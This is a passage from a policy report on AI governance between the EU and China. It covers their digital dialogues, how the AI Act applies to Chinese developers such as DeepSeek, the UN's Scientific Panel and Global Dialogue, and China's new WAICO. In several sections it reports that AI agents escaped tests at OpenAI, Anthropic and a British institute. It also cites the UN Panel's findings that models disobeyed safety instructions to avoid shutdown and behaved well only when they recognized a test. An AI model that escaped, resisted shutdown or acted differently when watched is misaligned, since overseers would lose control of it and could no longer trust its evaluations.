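The EU and China held their first High-level Digital Dialogue online in September 2020. Margrethe Vestager, then a Commission vice-president, and Vice Premier Liu He discussed AI, technical standards, product safety, digital taxation and research. According to the European Commission's *EU-China*, a press release from the same day, each side explained its approach and agreed to keep talking. Lower-ranking officials had been meeting since 2009 in a technical dialogue on information and communication technology. After 2020 both sets of meetings stopped for three years.

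The second High-level Digital Dialogue took place in Beijing on 18 September 2023. According to the European Commission, its delegation presented the draft AI Act and stressed that AI must respect human rights. IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals, reported that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, said the two sides had "distinct approaches and systems". The talks also came at a bad time, because the Commission had just announced an investigation into subsidies for Chinese electric cars, which Beijing called protectionist, according to Wang, Woo and Shen in *China and EU hold talks on AI, cross-border data flow*.

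The EU and China agreed to revive their ICT dialogue, but it is unclear whether they did. There seems to have been no third High-level Digital Dialogue. The first two were about ethics, markets and data, and neither press release mentions dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

The 2023 meeting produced one agreement that could serve as a model. The Commission and China's customs administration signed an action plan on the safety of products sold online, under which they quickly tell each other about unsafe products and hold workshops on each other's rules. A warning about a faulty phone charger is much simpler than one about an AI model. But unlike the US-China incident channel, the plan has a specific subject, and each side has named the agency responsible.

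### What the EU and China still discuss

The EU and China still meet often. On 24 March 2026, a senior EU diplomat and a Chinese major general led their fifteenth annual consultations on security and defense. *Security and Defence* (2026), published by the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, reports that they discussed Ukraine, maritime disputes in Asia, Iran, non-proliferation and space, but does not mention AI.

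The EU could follow Washington's example and attach AI to its trade talks with China, which have grown. In June the two sides agreed on a trade and investment consultation mechanism with four working groups and planned a ministerial meeting for October, according to *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions* (Ng, 2026). They also have a dialogue on export controls, and *China-EU talks yield progress in Brussels* (China Daily, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry saw progress in it. The EU could ask for a fifth working group, on AI, with the same risk Washington faces that a trade dispute would interrupt the work.

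The EU-China meeting that came closest to AI safety in 2026 was a round table in Hangzhou in September. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, organizes it with a Chinese counterpart. A European member, Luka Bogdan, warned that the consequences of AI getting out of control would be unforeseeable and very hard to manage. Miao Wei, a member of a Chinese political advisory body, called for more research on safety risks and for police cooperation against cross-border crime involving AI. The Chinese state outlet China.org.cn reported this in *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026). Neither organizer can commit a government, and much of the meeting was about jobs and aging populations.

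In July, at the UN's first Global Dialogue in Geneva, the EU made its most prominent statement on AI to an audience that included China. Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for digital policy, spoke for the EU and its member states. According to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he warned against a "race to the bottom" and asked that the UN's Scientific Panel be free of outside pressure. He said recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". Viola did not name China or propose a way to share the information. The risks he listed included harm to children, attacks on power grids and the replacement of artists and journalists, but not loss of control.

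That was before the summer's incidents with escaped AI agents became widely known, and the Commission has since become more direct. By October it had backed a call by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

### Why Brussels and Beijing distrust each other

In May 2026 the EU's ambassador to China, Jorge Toledo, listed the concerns he wanted Beijing to take seriously. They included market access, subsidies, critical raw materials, human rights and China's position on Russia's war against Ukraine, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns China dialogue is vital but not enough on key divisions* (2026). These disputes take up most of the time EU and Chinese leaders spend together. Toledo's account of the July 2025 EU-China summit covers trade, supply chains, Ukraine and global security, but not AI.

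They do not rule out cooperation, though, since the same summit produced a joint statement on climate change. Climate cooperation builds on years of technical work, and Chinese leaders see it as a strength of the relationship, but AI safety does not yet have either advantage.

Human rights are harder to set aside in AI policy than in climate policy, because AI can be used for surveillance. Gómez-Hernández and García García argue in *Anti-scale regulations* that AI increases the Chinese government's power to monitor its citizens, and that China exports this model of government through smart-city and public security systems. This is a good reason for the EU to avoid joint work on facial recognition or policing. This concern matters much less for joint tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

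The EU's dependence on the United States is another problem. Gómez-Hernández and García García think that if the world splits into technology blocs, Europe will almost certainly stay on the American side. Chinese scholars see this dependence too. In a 2025 China Daily article, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai describes an EU torn between its wish for strategic autonomy and its reliance on the United States for security.

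The EU's alliance with the United States makes Beijing wary of it, and the EU has too little influence over American AI policy for the alliance to make it a more useful go-between. The Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, while Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk.

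### France and Germany on their own

Individual member states have had somewhat more success in getting China to sign texts about AI. When Xi visited Paris in May 2024, France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. It supported safe and trustworthy AI and opened the way for China to take part in France's February 2025 summit. In June 2024, Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, signed a declaration of intent with China's cyberspace regulator in Beijing. It covered cross-border transfers of company data, which matter to German carmakers in China. Other German ministries reportedly complained that Wissing had not consulted them.

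Neither text sets up model tests or incident warnings. The French one was useful because it brought China to a meeting, and France could probably arrange that more easily than 27 governments acting together. The danger is that China will deal with whichever member state demands the least. This danger is smaller in AI regulation than in trade promotion because the Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models. France and Germany can lobby the Commission, but they cannot exempt a Chinese developer from those rules.

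### How the AI Act reaches a Chinese developer

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of 'substantive enforcement'") (Gao, 2026) tells Chinese business readers that the law includes providers outside the EU and lists the Commission's new powers article by article.

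A developer's obligations depend on whether its model is free and open-source and whether it poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. To count as open-source, a model needs public parameters and a licence that lets people use, change and share it. Many Chinese open-weight models meet this test. The table follows Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) and, on representatives, GDPR Local's *Article 54*.

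| Duty of a developer based in China | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
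| Appoint a representative in the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

Most of the safety benefit comes from the last row. The risks a developer must address there include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duty to report serious incidents also gives the EU something Australia lacked in the Medicare case.

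Article 54 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the representative to check that the developer has met its duties, keep the technical documentation for ten years, and give information to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, when the office gives reasons for its request. A Chinese company with a closed or high-risk model would therefore need someone in Europe who could answer questions about it.

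The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its capabilities or number of users.

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a developer with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

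The Commission prefers to begin with technical talks with companies rather than fines, and expects to use formal powers when those talks fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Developers have extra time, until August 2027, to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. These include DeepSeek's R1-0528, which answered many harmful requests in American tests.

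### An example: DeepSeek-V4

Europeans can download DeepSeek-V4, a newer open-weight model from the same company, so the Act applies. At a minimum, DeepSeek needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

DeepSeek has published the summary. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which grades such summaries, gave it a D+ for both transparency and usefulness in *GPAI Training Transparency*. That is among the lowest grades for transparency. But OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also received a D+ for usefulness, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Tencent, scored higher.

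Whether DeepSeek must also test V4 for biological or cyber risks depends mainly on how much computation it used to train the model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters active at each step by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek published both figures for V4's predecessor, V3: 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, so V4 would cross it if training took roughly three times as much computation as V3.

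V3 was the basis for R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, so one of the world's strongest models at the time was well below the threshold. EU policymakers then considered changing it, according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. If the threshold stays the same, a company that trains efficiently, as Chinese companies have to because of American chip controls, may avoid the safety duties even with a very capable model.

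If the Commission decided that V4 posed systemic risk, DeepSeek would lose the exemptions for open-source models. It would have to appoint a representative, test the model and report serious incidents. If DeepSeek ignored the AI Office, the office could still download V4 and test it without the company's help, which it cannot do with a closed American model. But the office could not learn from the parameters how DeepSeek had tested the model or what incidents the company knew about.

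Enforcement would be harder. A fine does little to a company with few assets or customers in Europe. A withdrawal order could stop DeepSeek from offering V4 to Europeans, but it would not delete the copies people have already downloaded. The Commission's power over open-weight models is therefore greatest before release, when a company still hopes to win European business customers and a delay can prevent harm.

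### Have Chinese companies responded?

No major Chinese developer has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that sets out how companies can comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is also missing from the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply, so not signing does not prove that Chinese developers are breaking the law.

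The training summaries are better evidence. On 7 August AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax (*Enforcement day is here!*, 2026). By early December its tracker also had summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, but still none from Alibaba or from Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says that they went to more than 30 providers, and that one set focused on companies that had not published summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks. Several Chinese companies fit that description, but Virkkunen did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux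 développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The start of enforcement probably persuaded some Chinese companies to publish, whether or not they got a letter. But AIAL says the documents are very hard to find, so it may have missed some in August. In either case, Chinese companies have complied with a European transparency rule without any agreement between governments. A summary of training data is a small concession, however, and does not show that a company would delay a release because EU regulators objected to its safety tests.

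The AI Office has also looked at DeepSeek more broadly. MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* reports that an internal document lists concerns about government surveillance, military applications and misuse. National regulators acted earlier, under privacy law. Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's app within days of R1's release. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes this as part of an "unprecedented wave of regulatory scrutiny".

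### The escaped American agents

The Commission has put its toughest public questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

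OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

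The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. If the exemption covers escapes during testing, the duty to report incidents would start only at release and be much less useful. A Chinese company, for example, would have no duty under the Act to tell the EU that an unreleased model had broken into a European hospital.

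Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They have to deal with the American cases first, and testing a Chinese model thoroughly also takes people who can read Chinese documentation and judge how the model behaves in Chinese.

European scrutiny has so far focused on data and state surveillance for Chinese developers, and on loss of control for American ones. This difference partly reflects known incidents. Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment at a British government institute, outside the EU, so the Commission would have an even weaker claim to investigate that escape. But if the Commission penalizes only American companies, Washington will call the law discriminatory, and if it fines a Chinese company first, Beijing will probably say what it said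 about electric cars. Asking developers from both countries the same questions about escaped agents would be the best defense against either charge.

### Would a joint EU-China mechanism work?

Chinese outlets have published several proposals for closer EU-China cooperation. The Tongji professor in China Daily wants a high-level dialogue on AI governance, a joint task force and a jointly supported risk-assessment center that would test models for vulnerabilities and give early warning of misuse. Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026) says that the two should cooperate and that the remaining question is where and how.

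Gómez-Hernández and García García are much less hopeful. They think the rivalry between the EU and China has moved from bilateral disagreement to a contest over forums and coalitions. Each side wants its own approach to become the norm. China sponsors UN resolutions on building AI capacity in poorer countries and exports its infrastructure, while the EU promotes the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention as models for others.

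The record since 2020 mostly supports them. The digital dialogues produced no joint work on AI, and the EU now puts more effort into international coalitions than into talks with Beijing. The Tongji proposal is part of the contest, because it would have the EU join China in resisting an American-led group. The EU could not accept that, and a center founded on those terms would immediately lose Washington's trust.

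Their argument is weaker against a small technical exchange. Two regulators can disagree about human rights and the UN and still tell each other that a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent. The AI Office could propose an arrangement like the one on unsafe products to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which already requires security assessments of generative AI. If the AI Office found a serious flaw in a Chinese open-weight model, it would tell the developer and the Chinese regulator before publishing the result. In return, it would ask Chinese authorities to warn it when they found a dangerous flaw in a model that Europeans use.

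China would get free safety tests of its models under such an arrangement, and the EU would get earlier warnings. Neither side would have to share the contents of dangerous tests or accept the other's law. Beijing might still refuse, or use the warnings mainly to protect its companies' reputations. The EU would lose little by trying, because it has to test these models anyway.

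## What has the United Nations built, and does it reach both powers?

The United Nations has built two bodies for civilian AI. The Scientific Panel consists of 40 experts who review AI research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, academics and civil society. Neither body can oblige China or the United States to do anything. China supports both. The United States let the UN General Assembly create them in August 2025 and has opposed them since, though it sent an official to speak at the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026.

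### From consensus to a contested vote

In 2024 the United States and China still backed each other's resolutions on AI. The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first AI resolution, which called for safe, secure and trustworthy systems that help countries develop, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. China's resolution followed in July, with American support. It dealt with helping poorer countries build AI capacity and called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Beijing could later cite against export controls. Neither resolution covered military AI.

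Supporting the other side's text committed a state to little, because General Assembly resolutions only make recommendations to states. But the Assembly can create UN bodies on its own authority. Minkara, writing for the UN's information center in Washington, traces the Panel to a recommendation from the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Member states promised a panel and a dialogue in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. The Assembly set up both eleven months later through Resolution 79/325.

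The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) must publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and can add shorter briefs on single topics. It reviews existing research and has no mandate to test models. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the Dialogue's task is to discuss cooperation and share lessons so that AI helps meet the UN's development goals and close digital divides. The task as described does not require governments to negotiate commitments.

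The consensus lasted less than a month. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States publicly opposed the Dialogue at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched it. By February 2026, the United States was voting against the Panel.

| Date | General Assembly decision | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
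| 21 March 2024 | Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote | Sponsored it | Co-sponsored it |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution on building AI capacity | Adopted without a vote | Supported it | Sponsored it |
| 26 August 2025 | Creation of the Panel and the Dialogue | Adopted by consensus | Let it pass | Joined the consensus |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Voted against | Voted for |

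### Who sits on the Panel

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats. The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), its culture and science agency UNESCO, and its digital technology office reviewed them, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed a list, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list at once.

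The United States had asked for the vote. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it objected to the Panel's Russian member, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, according to an Associated Press report in the Inquirer.

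China and the United States have two members each. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business, and Haitao Song heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. The Americans are Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a specialist in language processing at the University of Colorado. The US government voted against the body they serve on. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government, so none of them can speak for Beijing or Washington.

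The Panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organization. Neither power is among them, which protects the Panel from the charge that one rival is paying for it, but three governments and a foundation are a narrow funding base for a body meant to serve 193 states.

### What the Panel found in three months

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its first full report is due in 2027.

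The Panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence is accumulating of AI agents violating their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have disobeyed safety instructions so that they would not be shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognizing tests, so a model could behave well in a test and badly afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026).

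The members also write that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models and set their own thresholds for what is too dangerous to release. Government experts, they add, mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The report's examples of such thresholds come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its case study of dangerous hacking abilities covers Anthropic's Mythos. Chinese models appear mainly as a success story in a passage on open-source AI. The report therefore contains little information for comparing how Chinese and American companies test their models.

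But the report contains one uncomfortable finding for China. It compares open-weight models with closed ones and concludes that the developer of an open-weight model has almost no ability to prevent misuse after release. Wang, who helped write the report, founded the cloud business of the company that publishes Qwen, one of the best-known families of open-weight models. The members affirm only a broad consensus, so he may not agree with every line. Even so, a Western diplomat who wants to discuss open-weight models with Chinese officials can now start from a UN text with two Chinese co-authors.

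The largest omission is military AI, which resolution 79/325 puts outside the Panel's mandate. The Panel therefore also leaves out chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. It discusses misuse by non-state actors but says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about it. The Panel writes that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop a dangerous pathogen, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Kimmel's experts rated this area among the most promising for US-China talks, so better evidence on it would be useful to both governments.

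The report also does not set out to recommend policies, because its co-chairs thought doing so would politicize the Panel's work, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing. It still contains some policy advice. The Panel's members write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that governments most urgently need to regulate how persuasive AI systems are built, not just what they produce. An American official who suspects the UN of wanting to run AI would notice that they also call a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and frontier developers.

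The Panel will also find it hard to keep up with AI. Its report cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means two or three doublings between annual reports. Most public information about the agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic appeared after 1 July. The Panel can respond to such events with a brief, but escaped agents are not among the subjects it has named so far, which include the environment, child safety and governance instruments.

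### Who came to Geneva, and what they said

The first Global Dialogue, an unusually broad meeting on AI, was held on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives higher figures: more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

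The two countries that build the most capable models kept a low profile. Tanner and colleagues say the United States took part at working level. Richardson (2026), who attended, reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that the US speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She said that governments should use AI themselves, support workers and infrastructure, and treat industry as a full partner, because companies often understand AI development better than governments do.

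Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke for China and chose the session on AI divides. He called for the UN to be the main channel and for a focus on capacity-building. He also said that digital sovereignty gives countries the right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He invited everyone to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi Jinping spoke less than two weeks later. Beijing therefore seems to have put much more effort into its own conference than into the UN's.

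Neither speech, as reported, dealt with loss of control or with warnings about incidents. But according to Richardson, several leaders in Geneva, including Ireland's president, warned that top companies are moving towards AI that improves itself with less and less human control, and argued that only the UN has the legitimacy to stop it from crossing dangerous thresholds. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that Guterres named safety first among his four priorities, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which the Dialogue's mandate excludes.

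The main result was a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
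- Human rights, and children above all, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

Almost no government would object to these statements, though Washington might object to the last. The four do not include the Panel members' view that the control of autonomous systems is an unsolved problem, although delegates who had read the Panel's report six days earlier knew of it.

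### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

The Geneva meeting also produced a more modest idea of what the UN could do, called "Dialogue of Dialogues." That was originally the title of a 90-minute session on the second afternoon, according to the program in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the idea as a proposal to connect the many existing efforts to govern AI without creating a world regulator. For instance, a few countries might agree on a standard for marking AI-generated images, and the UN would help others adopt it or make their own rules compatible.

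Chatham House compares this approach to the UN's climate science panel, its civil aviation agency and the World Health Organization. The comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is. The International Health Regulations require states to notify the WHO of outbreaks that could become international emergencies, but the Dialogue of Dialogues includes no such duty.

Costa Rica gave the idea a target, which Chatham House calls "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Interoperability here means that countries keep their own rules but can use each other's information. The minimum would be shared terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports, and ways to test models in many languages.

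Suppose an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model breaks into a hospital's computers in Kenya, and a week later the same thing happens in Portugal. Kenya might record a cybercrime and Portugal a software fault, and nobody would connect them. If both countries used the same short form, listing the model's name, the access it had, what it did without permission and whether it was still running, an analyst in either country could see that one model had caused both incidents. Neither country would need Beijing's or Washington's consent to use the form. It would also help with a problem Gomez and Machado raised, that some small events matter only as part of a pattern.

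Some of the groundwork exists. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a scheme for classifying AI incidents, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an incident, according to Tanner and colleagues. Unless Congress overrides the states, American companies might therefore report incidents in a compatible format under state law, even if the federal government doesn't take part.

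A common form for reporting incidents looks feasible by the end of 2027, but comparable risk categories will take longer. Governments that use the same word for safety and national security will probably sort risks differently from the EU. Even with a common form, governments could still hide incidents, and the Panel notes that producers of open-weight models often cannot see how people use those models.

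### Does the UN make it easier to engage China?

Universal membership is the UN's clearest advantage. The Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The US-China incident channel also offers them nothing. At the UN they can at least demand that a government tell another state when models from its companies have entered that state's systems. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are among those who think the UN must lead. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity as other forums close.

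Beijing's preference for the UN helps less than it might seem to. China voted for the Panel, and within a week of the Panel's report Fudan University in Shanghai posted an analysis, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Chinese officials would find it awkward to dismiss the Panel's findings as American propaganda. But right after the vote in February, China's representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Jia also talked about capacity-building in Geneva. China made its arrangement for incident warnings with Washington alone. It seems to value the UN mainly for its development agenda and for the limits it puts on American influence, and to prefer bilateral talks for sensitive safety matters.

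American opposition is the UN's most serious weakness here. A week after the vote on the Panel, Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the rejection as a defence of sovereignty. China also appeals to sovereignty. Each government means that other countries should be free of its rival's technology or rules, but both would use the same argument against a UN body that tried to inspect their laboratories.

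The opposition has limits. In June a State Department official said the United States opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Sharing incident reports could count as such coordination if no one presented it as the start of global regulation. The next US administration, which takes office three weeks before the Panel members' terms end on 11 February 2029, could also take a different view of their successors.

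The UN's good relations with Beijing may make this harder. In August, China's foreign ministry and the UN held a conference in Xi'an on AI and human development, which the UN's deputy secretary-general attended. The ministry's spokesman said her presence and Guterres's at Chinese AI events showed that China supports the UN's central role, according to Xinhua's *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development* (2026). So far the UN has given China prestige without getting any visible concession on safety.

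The need for agreement among so many governments weakened the co-chairs' four points, as critics complain, but it affected the Panel much less. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line before publication, whereas the AI experts had full discretion over their text. What they wrote about deception and loss of control reflects that freedom. Governments that want the Panel to stay useful should resist any proposal to make its wording subject to their approval.

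The Panel's lack of access to frontier laboratories is harder to fix. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment in Britain, staff at the AI Security Institute could examine what had happened, while the Panel could only have read what they published. Much of the Panel's safety evidence comes from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, so the Panel's own report adds more authority than new facts. National institutes and the EU's AI Office could give the Panel findings with the trade secrets removed, but it still could not settle a dispute if a Chinese company and an American agency gave different accounts of the same incident.

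The UN's agenda may also make it harder to discuss safety. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups put safety first. Indonesia's minister told the meeting that the principle was "capacity before compliance". A diplomat who wants to discuss escaped agents may have to spend two days on connectivity and skills.

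This objection is weaker than it looks, because most countries also lack the capacity to test AI. The Panel notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. It suggests national and regional AI safety institutes as one way to build skills. Training people in Nairobi or Jakarta to test models in Swahili or Indonesian would meet the developing countries' demand and find dangerous flaws that laboratories in California and Hangzhou had missed. China could hardly oppose this after asking for capacity-building so often, and Washington might accept it more easily than a standard. The UN already has 623 AI capacity-building projects across 66 of its bodies, a UNESCO official said in Geneva, but only 87 of them involve more than one body. Redirecting some of these projects towards testing would probably do more for safety than another declaration.

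Some of the experts Brookings convened in July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without US-China cooperation on a specific issue, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models. One of them said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

### What binds the two powers, and what comes next

Nothing in the mandate of the Panel or the Dialogue binds the United States or China. Neither country has to give the Panel data, answer its findings, attend the Dialogue or report an incident to the UN. The Dialogue of Dialogues would not be able to constrain either power, as Chatham House concedes. The UN could register a treaty between the two governments and host its secretariat, but they would have to negotiate it first.

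The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Participants in Geneva complained that African experts often fail to get visas for AI meetings, and the move to the United States could make visas even harder to get for those who are not official delegates.

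A third meeting of the Dialogue is uncertain. The UN describes the Dialogue as annual, but the clause of resolution 79/325 in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) schedules only the sessions of 2026 and 2027. The General Assembly would have to extend it, perhaps when it reviews the Global Digital Compact next year. By then Guterres, who has championed both bodies, will have left office. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue by acting alone but could give it less attention and fewer staff. The states that want the Dialogue to continue could improve its chances by bringing a finished incident form to New York and starting to use the form among themselves.

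## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and does it help?

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN's first Global Dialogue closed in Geneva, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed the organization and will host it. Its main purpose is to help developing countries obtain and use AI. The agreement also commits members to address AI risks together, but China was still setting up the organization in November, and WAICO has not yet done anything for AI safety.

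### What the agreement sets up

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until the signing a year later, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not part of the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

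Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examines the agreement article by article. A Council of the member states makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough, provided two-thirds of all members attend.

China counted 38 signatories in November. If all of them ratify, attend and vote, a decision that some members oppose will need 26 votes, and 13 members can block it. If only the minimum of 26 attend, 18 votes will be enough. China has no formal veto, though few members may want to vote against the host.

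WAICO's members pay annual contributions based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, which charges the least developed countries least. The Council can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, as long as the money does not distort the organization's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore pay for some of WAICO's work if the Council agreed. Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave with at least a year's notice.

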